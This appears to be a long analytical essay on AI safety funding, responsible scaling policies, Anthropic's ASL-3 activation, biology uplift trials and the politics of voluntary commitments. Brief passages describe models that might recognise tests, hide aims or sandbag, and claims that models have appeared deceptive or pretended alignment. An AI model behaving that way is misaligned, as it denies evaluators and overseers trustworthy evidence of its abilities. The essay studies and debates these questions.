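The grants from the benchmark request went mostly to university researchers. The table lists five of these grants, using Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*, a similar page from Good Ventures, and copies of the grants database such as Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Open Philanthropy's main funder.

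| Recipient | Amount | What the benchmark measures | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University (Percy Liang) | $2,937,000 | Agents' cybersecurity abilities | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford University (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | $880,000 | Models' ideas for machine-learning research | Longterm Wiki |
| Princeton University (Arvind Narayanan) | $863,143 | Ability to do AI research and development | Longterm Wiki |
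| Cambridge in America (Lorenzo Pacchiardi and two others) | $517,693 | Performance on data-science tasks | Longterm Wiki |
| Daniel Kang | $265,000 | Agents' hacking abilities | Good Ventures |

The first four grants add up to about $5.2 million, roughly a fifth of the $25 million. Kang's grant came in April 2025, after the request had closed. The British and American governments' AI safety institutes soon ran two of the funded benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Cybench, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released those models.

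Open Philanthropy funded other parts of the system. One of its newsletters lists grants to Modulo Research, partly for capability evaluations, and to OpenMined, which was developing software to let outside auditors access advanced models without exposing company secrets.

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published a new request for proposals, this time devoted entirely to evaluations. *Capability evaluations are not on track* asked for harder tests of catastrophic risks, better methods for interpreting and predicting test results, and ways for outsiders to examine models as security tightened. At the time, Open Philanthropy also had a separate request open for technical safety research, on which it expected to spend about $40 million in five months.

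### METR's money

METR does not name Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving among its supporters. A large grant to METR would have been the most direct way to support Karnofsky's idea, because METR wrote the general case for RSPs. METR's list of supporters ends with "many others", so a smaller contribution is possible.

An older connection runs through the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit Christiano founded, where METR began as a team. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists two grants to the centre for general support, one of $265,000 in March 2022 and one of $1.25 million intended to last two years from November 2022. Both came before Karnofsky took leave to work on standards, so his campaign for RSPs cannot explain them.

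METR could not apply to the 2023 benchmark request because Cotra is married to Christiano, who ran METR's parent organisation at the time. METR's first funding on an institutional scale came from the Audacious Project, a group of donors based at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the donors gave about $38 million to Canary, a joint project with RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and METR's share was about $17 million.

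Open Philanthropy later funded RAND's work on the same project, Canary. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* records a September 2025 gift of $10 million over three years. METR did not receive the gift but may have benefited from having a better-funded partner.

The personal ties were closer than the financial ones. Karnofsky was an unpaid adviser to METR but is no longer affiliated with it, according to METR's *Holden Karnofsky*. Cotra has since joined METR's technical staff. METR takes no money from AI companies, but uses free access to their models. Barnes explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR once accepted some donations from individual employees of these companies, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations from any employee of a leading AI company, which would exclude Karnofsky.

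### How much Karnofsky's view explains

Karnofsky's influence is easiest to trace in the February 2025 request. It says that if-then commitments rely on accurate evaluations and suit people who disagree about how fast AI will progress, which is close to his argument for them. Its list of capabilities worth testing draws on the tripwires he had proposed two months earlier. Catherine Brewer drafted most of the text with Alex Lawsen. Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy by then, so his influence came through his published writing.

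The evidence is weaker for the 2023 requests. Karnofsky was director of AI strategy when Open Philanthropy published them, and he was working on closely related questions. In Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, he said he had spent the previous year studying which AI capabilities might lead to a catastrophe, how to catch early signs of them and what protections they would require. But Cotra drafted most of the benchmark request, with Max Nadeau and Isabel Juniewicz, and its long list of acknowledgements does not include Karnofsky. She told the survey participants that she wanted work like METR's. She and Karnofsky could easily have got the idea of capability-based precautions from the same people, since he was working with METR and she was married to Christiano.

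Funding for AI risk was likely to grow in any case. In the comments on Karnofsky's *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, a reader asked whether spending on long-term risks would decrease under Alexander Berger, the remaining chief executive. Moskovitz replied that he expected it to increase, because another large funder, the FTX Future Fund, had disappeared and he had come to think that powerful AI would arrive sooner.

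The two requests were also small for the organisation. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports that its annual giving had passed $750 million, and the requests led to $27 million in grants, less than 4% of that. A few convinced staff could plausibly have won support for a programme of this size without changing the organisation's strategy.

Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that even Open Philanthropy's AI-focused staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough, and that they had never decided by majority vote. The organization's May 2023 newsletter (Open Philanthropy, 2023) included his own list of 12 policy ideas along with the news of Karnofsky's leave.

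It was unclear to outsiders who had the power to make funding decisions, and Karnofsky acknowledged the confusion about his role when he left. The published descriptions of the evaluation grants do not name him. Trevor Levin, of the AI governance team, recommended the gift for Canary and a $6 million gift recorded in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. METR could not apply because of Cotra's conflict of interest, but there is no comparable public account of which decisions, if any, Karnofsky stayed out of.

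Karnofsky probably had more influence on what Open Philanthropy thought evaluations were for than on whether it paid for them. It might well have funded much the same benchmarks in 2023 without him, because Cotra also wanted them to settle disagreements about how soon powerful AI would come.

### The complaint that pause campaigners got nothing

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbying for a pause. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause. She believes that it lied to her and that it serves Anthropic's interests. Her group has other donors, including the Future of Life Institute.

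Elmore offers no document that shows such a motive, and Karnofsky's marriage is not enough to establish one. She also gives a less sinister explanation, that many people in AI safety fear losing their reputation with the companies, and their access to them, if they support a pause. Reputation and access would matter a great deal to anyone promoting RSPs, because a voluntary policy needs a company's consent. A funder could therefore avoid pause campaigns to protect its influence over companies, which would favour Anthropic even if nobody intended that.

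Elmore projected a yearly budget of $440,000, so the $25 million that Open Philanthropy spent on benchmarks would have funded her group for more than 50 years. Cost can't have been the obstacle, but a funder might think that a campaign would do harm. One reader who replied to Elmore thought people simply disagreed about how the public would receive a pause movement and how much safety researchers could achieve inside the companies.

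Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, wanted Congress to pass strong safety legislation. In 2025 he appealed to individual donors because the usual funders had turned him down and the centre had only enough money for 30 more days. The centre later closed. Open Philanthropy told him that it respected the centre's thinking on policy but doubted its political skill. It also said that it set an especially high bar for groups that lobby, because donations to them are politically sensitive and get worse tax treatment, which makes the money scarce.

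Green-Lowe objected that the letter contained no scores or benchmarks, so he could not tell how the centre compared with the research groups that received funding. His complaint about the process is fair, but the refusal is poor evidence of Karnofsky's influence. Several other funders of AI safety work also declined to support the centre, and the centre sought legislation rather than a pause.

### Research before advocacy

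*And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a post about the centre's closure, estimates that the AI safety movement had three times as many people doing governance research as advocacy. It sensibly explains the imbalance by noting that failed research usually wastes only effort, while failed advocacy can turn AI into a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. Karnofsky feared a botched partial pause for much the same reason. But the post argues that anyone who thinks AI could transform the world within five years has to accept some of those risks, because research may not produce results in time.

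Staff at Open Philanthropy similarly said they had spent most of their AI money on training people and on basic research because they were uncertain how large the risks were and what would reduce them. Muehlhauser also counted company RSPs among the concrete achievements that came mostly from years of work behind the scenes rather than from "splashy public communications". Yet in the same post he called a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and encouraged people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to say so loudly and repeatedly. Advocates could reasonably ask why his diagnosis did not lead to more money for building political will.

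In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), Habryka argues that Moskovitz, the main donor, became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, which restricted what Open Philanthropy could support. Muehlhauser confirmed part of this. Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but he said his team recommended such groups to other donors and that good opportunities were scarcer than money. If Habryka is right, Moskovitz's caution would explain some refusals better than Karnofsky's preference for RSPs does.

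Some grants count against the complaint. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* quotes a report that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, received large grants from Open Philanthropy for both its lobbying and charitable arms. In the comments on *Where I am donating in 2024*, the person who investigated a grant to Palisade Research pointed out that Open Philanthropy had recommended the grant. The donor who wrote that post had ranked Palisade in his top five alongside PauseAI US, and knew of no strategy that Open Philanthropy had explicitly blacklisted. A staff member also denied that protests by the leaders of AI Safety Camp, a training programme, had influenced the decision not to fund it.

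These cases show that Open Philanthropy would fund advocacy and did not automatically reject people who protested. But neither grant was for a campaign to pause AI, so the cases do not address Elmore's complaint.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, an increase of more than 50%, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It hired Caleb Watney from the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, to lead its work on American AI policy and its relations with government. It also expected to spend more on AI governance in 2026, but closed its open request for governance proposals so that staff could spend more time looking for important gaps themselves. Until it opens another, a pause group's chances of funding depend more on whether staff see the lack of a pause campaign as an important gap.

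## Whether evaluations can show when to stop

An if-then commitment reduces risk only if tests warn the developer early enough to act. For Karnofsky's political argument to hold, the warning must also convince people who doubt the danger. METR admitted in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that warn early without constant false alarms, which was the standard it had set. Christiano's estimate of well over 90% for Anthropic's first ASL-3 threshold covered only whether the warning would come in time. He gave no figure for false alarms, and he called the tests behind the threshold extremely rough.

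A test can give timely warnings and still persuade few people. Suppose, for illustration, that it flags 95% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones. Someone who starts with a 10% suspicion that a new model is dangerous should raise it to about 26% after a positive result:

(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 0.26

When a test flags a model as dangerous, that is a good reason to take precautions. But a sceptic who previously saw a 1% chance that the model was dangerous should raise that estimate only to about 3%. To bring the sceptic to even odds, the test would have to flag fewer than one in a hundred harmless models.

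### The warning of May 2025

Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 is the best-documented case of a company reaching one of its own thresholds. Ho and Berg (2025) explained in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, weapons such as a pandemic pathogen. The policy then in force required stricter protections if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not established that the model was sufficiently far below it.

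Anthropic had decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated them but said it had not yet determined whether the model required them. Anthropic later said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), staff had started preparing the protections before any model needed them.

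In one test, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives an average score of 25% for people who had only the internet and 63% for people who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. The model multiplied the score by 2.53, close to the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as the ASL-3 line. All the participants made critical mistakes.

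The group using the model scored 63%, below the line of 70%, which is 2.8 times the control group's score. But Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points around the 63%, so the test could not show which side of the line the model was on. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). That report lists no such trial for the six other developers it covers.

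The threshold worked as a precaution, since Anthropic tightened its protections before any known catastrophe. Christiano had expected this, although a single example provides little evidence about a probability of 90%. The threshold was much less effective as a signal to others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but conceded in February 2026 that its own uncertainty had made its case weak.

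The company gave three reasons why it still could not tell how dangerous Opus 4 and its successors were. It did not know how skilled an attacker would be. Experts disagreed about how much tacit knowledge matters, meaning practical skill that is hard to learn from text. And testers had to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous work.

After Opus 4, Anthropic gave ASL-3 protections to every model of similar or greater general ability, and ran its expensive human trials only on weaker models that might not need those protections. This saved effort, but it meant Anthropic stopped running the trials on the models most likely to produce convincing evidence of danger.

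A timely warning also has to lead to a complete response. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described a gap in safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

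### The randomised trial

In February 2026, more than nine months after the activation, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised controlled trial. He did not name the trial and called its results forthcoming, but he probably meant one run by the non-profit Active Site. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs. Luca Righetti, who had called for such a trial in 2024, was one of the study's senior authors.

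Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked their access to AI.

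Participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and made them choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

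| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

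A sceptic can take the main result as evidence that AI gave beginners little practical help, while someone more worried can reply that the trial was too small. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group to succeed. Far fewer did, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also could not have settled whether the models had reached Karnofsky's example of a tripwire, a 10% chance of success for a person with the model's help. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 13%. The tasks were easier than a real project in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and nobody had to join the steps into one continuous process.

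The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences to use. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

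In the same month, however, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on tests done at a computer from about 5% to over 17%. Both results can be right, because AI may supply knowledge that beginners cannot yet put into practice. Neither shows how much that knowledge would help someone with more skill or time than the trial's participants.

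Righetti wrote for METR (2026) that companies had released four new leading models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, and he thought the shortage of people who could run such studies was a bigger obstacle than the money. He proposed a trial about every six months, with quick tests for each new model in between. That schedule would be reasonable for a model that the developer can restrict later, but not for one that has public weights or is too dangerous in the meantime. Righetti also advised companies to develop protections before a trial showed they were necessary, as Anthropic had done for ASL-3.

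### The grey zone

Karnofsky calls the situation Anthropic reached in 2025 a grey zone. A developer enters it when it can no longer show that the risk from its models is low, and leaves it when it can convince others that the risk is high. He admitted that in 2023 he and METR had imagined a single line between safe and dangerous models. They had expected developers to cross it early enough to avoid putting the public at serious risk, but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance.

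If a company loses the ability to show that its model is safe long before anyone can show that the model is dangerous, no single threshold can mark both points. A company that stops once it can no longer show safety will probably stop alone. Karnofsky feared that other people would think it was raising a false alarm, and that rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. If the company instead waits until the danger can be shown, others may join it, but until then it has imposed a risk on everyone without being able to show that the risk was small.

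The gap remained in August 2026, 15 months after the activation, when Webull reported that Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. This was a firmer position than in 2025, but still a precautionary one.

An uncertain warning was enough to justify ASL-3 because the protections were manageable for the company. The protections planned for more capable models included securing the weights against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that within about two years unless Anthropic paused, possibly for years, or slowed down almost as much. Few companies would accept a halt of several years on the kind of weak evidence that can justify a filter. Karnofsky also felt enormous pressure to find that models were below the higher thresholds, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments.

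Supporters of a pause can argue from the same facts that if developers must prove their models safe, there is no grey zone, because any model not shown to be safe is forbidden. Karnofsky wrote that he had overestimated policymakers' willingness to assume that AI is dangerous until someone proves it safe. The size of the grey zone therefore depends on politics as well as on the quality of the tests. The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that the public may be more willing than the government to put the burden of proof on developers.

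### Tests that models outgrow

For years, companies could cite biology tests on which their models did worse than experts. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and Righetti concluded that such tests could no longer clearly rule out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic found that all the models it had assessed beat the expert average on a similar test, and it now reports the scores only to track the trend.

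In February 2026, harder tests with human participants could still give a clear answer. Anthropic asked biologists with doctoral-level training to work out, with a model's help, how to reconstruct a difficult virus. It would rule out the higher danger level if their plans contained at least 1.8 critical failures on average, and they contained 5.6. At least one threshold was therefore still outside the grey zone, though this result concerned help for experts rather than beginners.

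The evidence was weaker for AI that automates research. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February. METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument in May, with access to some unpublished material, and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. One of its main complaints was a lack of analytical rigour. By August, models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and the company rated the risk "low", with less conviction than before.

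Companies can respond by writing harder tests, but they may also have to rewrite the threshold. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, notes that Anthropic replaced some short definitions with more detailed ones in August. More detail can make a threshold easier to apply, but when a company changes the definition just as its models approach the threshold, outsiders have to work out whether the new version is clearer or merely easier to stay under.

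A model can also score low on the remaining tests because testers failed to draw out its full ability. Independent reviewers of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model released later in 2026, agreed that it probably could not replace the expertise needed to design a new biological or chemical weapon. But in one design test, human participants had two to three hours, while the model could use about $50 of computation. The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and asked Anthropic to show how the model's score changed with a larger budget. They also found that the human side of the assessment might have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had judged the model's help with chemical weapons.

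A capable model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. It might hide an aim its developers would object to, or deliberately do badly at a task, which researchers call sandbagging. Running more tests would not correct this, because every result would be wrong in the same direction. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence about the model. In August the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Webull reported that it did so partly because recent disclosures about models' behaviour during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

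### What a risk-management standard would ask

Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards for European and international bodies, argued in October 2023 that RSPs had the wrong starting point. He compared them with ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for managing risk. Under ISO 31000, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept. It then looks systematically for things that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and reduces the risks until they are within the limit. After that, it keeps watching for changes and reports to the people affected.

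Campos found three main things missing from RSPs:

- **A stated acceptable risk.** A company could say that a model had passed its tests without saying what chance of catastrophe remained. His example of a proper limit was a 1% chance of killing more than 1% of people.
- **Probabilities.** Anthropic had called some accidents "speculative" and "unlikely" without explaining how unlikely it meant.
- **A systematic search for risks.** The policies tested for a few dangers that their writers had thought of. They might miss others, such as a danger that arises only when a model combines several abilities.

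He wanted companies to use capability tests to monitor known risks, but thought the tests could not replace an overall assessment. He also thought a company failed to meet the standard if it did not understand its system well enough to show that the risk was acceptable, so a company in Karnofsky's grey zone would already have failed.

Campos took his benchmark from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires reactor designs to have a calculated rate of no more than one core-damage event in 10,000 years of operation. If 400 reactors just met this limit, one of them would suffer core damage about every 25 years. Modern designs have far lower rates, and Campos cited about one event in a million years for the best operating plants.

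Campos's criticism identifies a real weakness in tripwires. But ISO 31000 lets each organisation set its own risk limit, so a developer could follow every step and still choose a limit that the public would find outrageous. He conceded that many specialists considered the existing standards weak, and that these would need a great deal of work to suit general-purpose AI.

Anthropic's Risk Reports have since moved part of the way towards his approach. They cover four kinds of catastrophe and rate the overall risk from each, after protections, both for the company alone and for an industry in which every developer behaved as Anthropic does. The ratings are still words, which makes the August change hard to interpret. Anthropic said its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but it chose "low" because it was less certain. A reader cannot tell from such a rating whether the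 company thinks a disaster has become more likely or is only less sure of its estimate.

### Whether anyone can estimate the probabilities

Campos wanted risk managers, AI experts and forecasters to estimate risks, such as the yearly chance that a particular state would steal an ASL-3 model, and to publish their methods and results. Engineers can calculate reactor risks because they know a plant's parts and often how frequently each one fails. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for a language model, and attackers can change plans when a defence works. Campos replied that nuclear engineers also lacked data in the 1970s and learned to make such estimates by trying.

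Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before they knew the result of the randomised trial. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

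The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If a regulator set a limit of one such outbreak in 10,000 years, or 0.01% a year, the estimate at the bottom of that range would be within the limit, while the median would be 30 times the limit. A real limit on AI would be even harder to apply, because someone would have to work out how much of the risk came from AI.

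New evidence did help. After the group learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts, its median estimate of outbreak risk moved to 0.2%, and the answers became noticeably closer together. The estimates also moved in a sensible direction. When Parry and colleagues asked about a hypothetical later trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded but only 5% of the internet group did, the median rose to 0.7%.

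Estimates like these can show whether a risk is rising and where experts disagree. They are much too scattered to support a limit as precise as one in 10,000, unless the rule also specifies whose estimate counts. If the rule counted uncertainty against the developer, as Campos wanted, a 200-fold disagreement might be enough to stop development. His approach could then come close to an immediate pause, and people who rejected a pause would have the same reasons to reject his approach.

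### Commitments written in hindsight

Another response to ambiguous tests is a retroactive if-then commitment, in which companies honour the conditions they would have set several years ago, before the ambiguity arose. A writer who proposed this on LessWrong, a forum about AI risk and rationality, imagined a list from 2020 on which one trigger for a pause was AI that appeared deceptive or misaligned, or that pretended to be aligned. In the writer's view, models had since done everything on the list or come close, so development should stop until safety researchers had agreed on protections and companies had put them in place.

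The proposal addresses a real danger. People get used to things that would once have alarmed them, and a company can find a reason to discount each new warning. The writer did not think borderline cases weakened the argument, because a pause should begin when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for certainty.

But nobody made these commitments in 2020, so supporters of a pause can easily imagine triggers that have since been met, and opponents can easily imagine ones that have not. People in 2020 might also have chosen triggers based on mistaken beliefs about what else would be true once they were met. Many would probably have expected an AI that outscored virologists to greatly help an amateur in a laboratory. Even in 2025, the experts who forecast the trial's results expected a large effect, but the trial did not find one. Dropping a trigger because of evidence like this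 is different from dropping it because it has become inconvenient.

The forecasting study suggests a way to tell these apart in future. Its participants said in advance how much more worried they would be if a later trial found a larger effect. Developers and governments could likewise say in advance what they would do after a given result. Righetti gave an increase of 15 percentage points in beginners' success as an example of a result that would matter. A company that had announced its response to such a result beforehand could still break its word, but would find it harder to claim that the result was ambiguous.

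## Whether voluntary commitments delay binding rules or prepare them

People who call RSPs a delay tactic may be making any of three claims. The first is that companies adopt the policies to avoid regulation, which only lobbying records and private deliberations could show. The second is that the policies postpone or weaken regulation whatever the companies intended, which can be judged only by comparing what governments did with what they would otherwise have done. The third is that the word "responsible" makes continued scaling look safe, which depends on how people understand the word. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a company could sincerely want strict laws and still make them less likely by appearing to have the danger under control.

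### The campaign before Bletchley Park

The charge became a public campaign within weeks of the first RSP. Britain was about to host an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture and had been invited, accused technology companies of trying to "capture" the summit. *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears* (Stacey and Milmo, 2023) reported that he believed heads of government were about to agree on a style of regulation that would leave companies almost free to develop "god-like" AI.

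Leahy was also one of the people behind Control AI, a group formed that October to influence the summit. The group was anonymous at first but later named Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as its director. It hired a truck to circle Parliament Square showing a video in which Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%. The slogan on the back was "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". The slogan was wrong about the contents of Anthropic's RSP, which set limits and promised a pause if the company reached them unprepared. But nobody outside Anthropic could force it to keep that promise.

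In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, Control AI says it made AI front-page news in Britain, reversed an endorsement of scaling policies and kept the summit's communiqué from endorsing them. It also says that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, refused to use the term when asked to and gave a speech recognising AI as a major extinction risk.

The communiqué left out RSPs, but the campaign may not have been the reason. Fortune (2023) described a draft from 19 October or earlier that called for more transparency from companies, clear evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. Even in this draft, the quoted passages did not endorse RSPs, and the final text made nearly the same requests.

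The British government still promoted responsible scaling under a similar name, even if Sunak avoided the phrase itself. It had asked leading companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, the first of which was "responsible capability scaling." It published their answers in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) five days before the summit. In *On the UK Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz counted the push for such policies among the summit's substantive areas.

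However, governments at Bletchley did not accept the policies as sufficient. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* quoted Alexandra van Huffelen, a Dutch minister, who compared the companies' presentations to "school kids marking their own homework". In a statement on safety testing, the UK government and its partners said that governments were responsible for the overall rules and for setting standards, and would increasingly ensure that outsiders tested the models. But the governments did not agree on any binding rules at the summit.

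### The dispute over the name

In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (Campos, 2023), Siméon Campos proposed renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and starting each one with a disclaimer. The disclaimer would say that the company had made the commitments unilaterally during a race, that it could not show they were enough to manage catastrophic risks, and that governments should not adopt them as public policy. The company would also publish a separate list of the measures it thought sufficient, for governments to turn into law. Campos thought "catastrophic scaling" might be a better description if a company could not rule out a 1% risk of extinction.

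Christiano agreed with part of this. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), he saw some value in developers publicly claiming to act responsibly, because critics could then challenge them to defend the claim. But he thought the name "responsible scaling policy" would do harm if it gave people a false sense of security, and conceded that it "may not be the right name". He cared more about whether a policy specified dangerous capabilities, the protections they required and what the company would do if it lacked those protections.

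Other critics disliked the word "scaling". Oliver Habryka thought "responsible scaling" implied that companies could scale responsibly and should normally keep scaling. Mowshowitz suggested "Conditional Pause Commitments", which describes METR's proposal more precisely but would have been harder to get companies to accept.

The original name did not spread far. OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, and by 2024 Karnofsky was writing about if-then commitments. These names avoid calling the developer responsible, but they omit the most useful part of Campos's suggestion, which was to make clear that the commitments are voluntary. The claim that the original name misled people is plausible but untested, and neither Campos nor Christiano offered evidence of how officials or the public understood it.

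### What Karnofsky's financial interests show

One reader of *We're Not Ready* found the first half very close to his own view and wondered whether Karnofsky ended up preferring RSPs to a pause because of his conflict of interest. Karnofsky's financial interest did favour RSPs over a pause.

This gives readers a reason to discount the judgements they have to take on trust, such as his estimate that there was little danger of governments treating RSPs as sufficient. He gave no calculation or historical comparison for it, and a financial interest could influence that kind of judgement without the person noticing.

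The conflict of interest is much less reason to doubt claims that other people can check, including what later laws required. It also doesn't show that RSPs delay regulation, because a person with a financial interest may still be right. Christiano, who had no spouse at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion. He did have a tie to the company, as one of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board.

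He called for regulation stricter than the companies' own rules, which went against his interest. That counts in his favour, though he risked little when no such law was close to passing.

### What supporters and critics expected governments to do

Christiano, METR and Karnofsky, the main supporters of RSPs, all said in essays published or revised between 24 and 27 October 2023 that the policies could not replace regulation. Christiano expected some companies to refuse to adopt RSPs and others to have too little oversight. He also thought the public should demand more safety than developers would volunteer.

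He said a government that shared his view of the risk might immediately require extra protections before anyone trained a larger model, even if this caused a long delay, or limit how quickly companies increased the computing power behind their best models. Yet he had mostly recommended RSPs where he thought the likely alternative was to do less. He admitted that he was not a policy expert and was relying partly on his impression that people with more experience agreed with him.

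Leahy and Alfour thought RSPs were already doing damage because AI companies were using them to "safety-wash" continued scaling. In the comments on *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*, Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views and had often said that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk. His reply answers an accusation of dishonesty, but a company could still quote him selectively to defend continued scaling.

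A commenter on Christiano's essay described a different danger, regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it. Companies might persuade governments to turn RSPs into law, which would make the companies look safe and draw attention away from stricter measures. Christiano also thought governments might copy RSPs, but he considered this a route to better law.

Karnofsky predicted that if tougher rules had strong political support, company policies would become a minimum for the law. Without that support, he thought the policies might be the best protection available.

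Campos objected that when Karnofsky called RSPs a good compromise with people who held different views, he considered only people less worried than he was. Karnofsky answered that compromising with those who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress. Critics who wanted more caution had reason to fear that the compromise would fall short of what they thought safe.

Supporters can point to aviation as a precedent. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes how safety practices that airlines first adopted through industry associations later became the basis for federal regulation. But Campos doubted that any industry had substantially improved such a framework within a few years, and noted that aviation had taken decades and many crashes. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided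 over the Grand Canyon. The precedent supports the idea that voluntary practices can become law, but is not reassuring about a technology whose first serious accident might be irreversible.

### What governments and companies agreed to

Lawmakers took up responsible scaling at about the same time as companies. On 13 September 2023, six days before Anthropic's RSP took effect, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 294. According to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*, the bill outlined provisions for responsible scaling and for companies' liability for safety risks.

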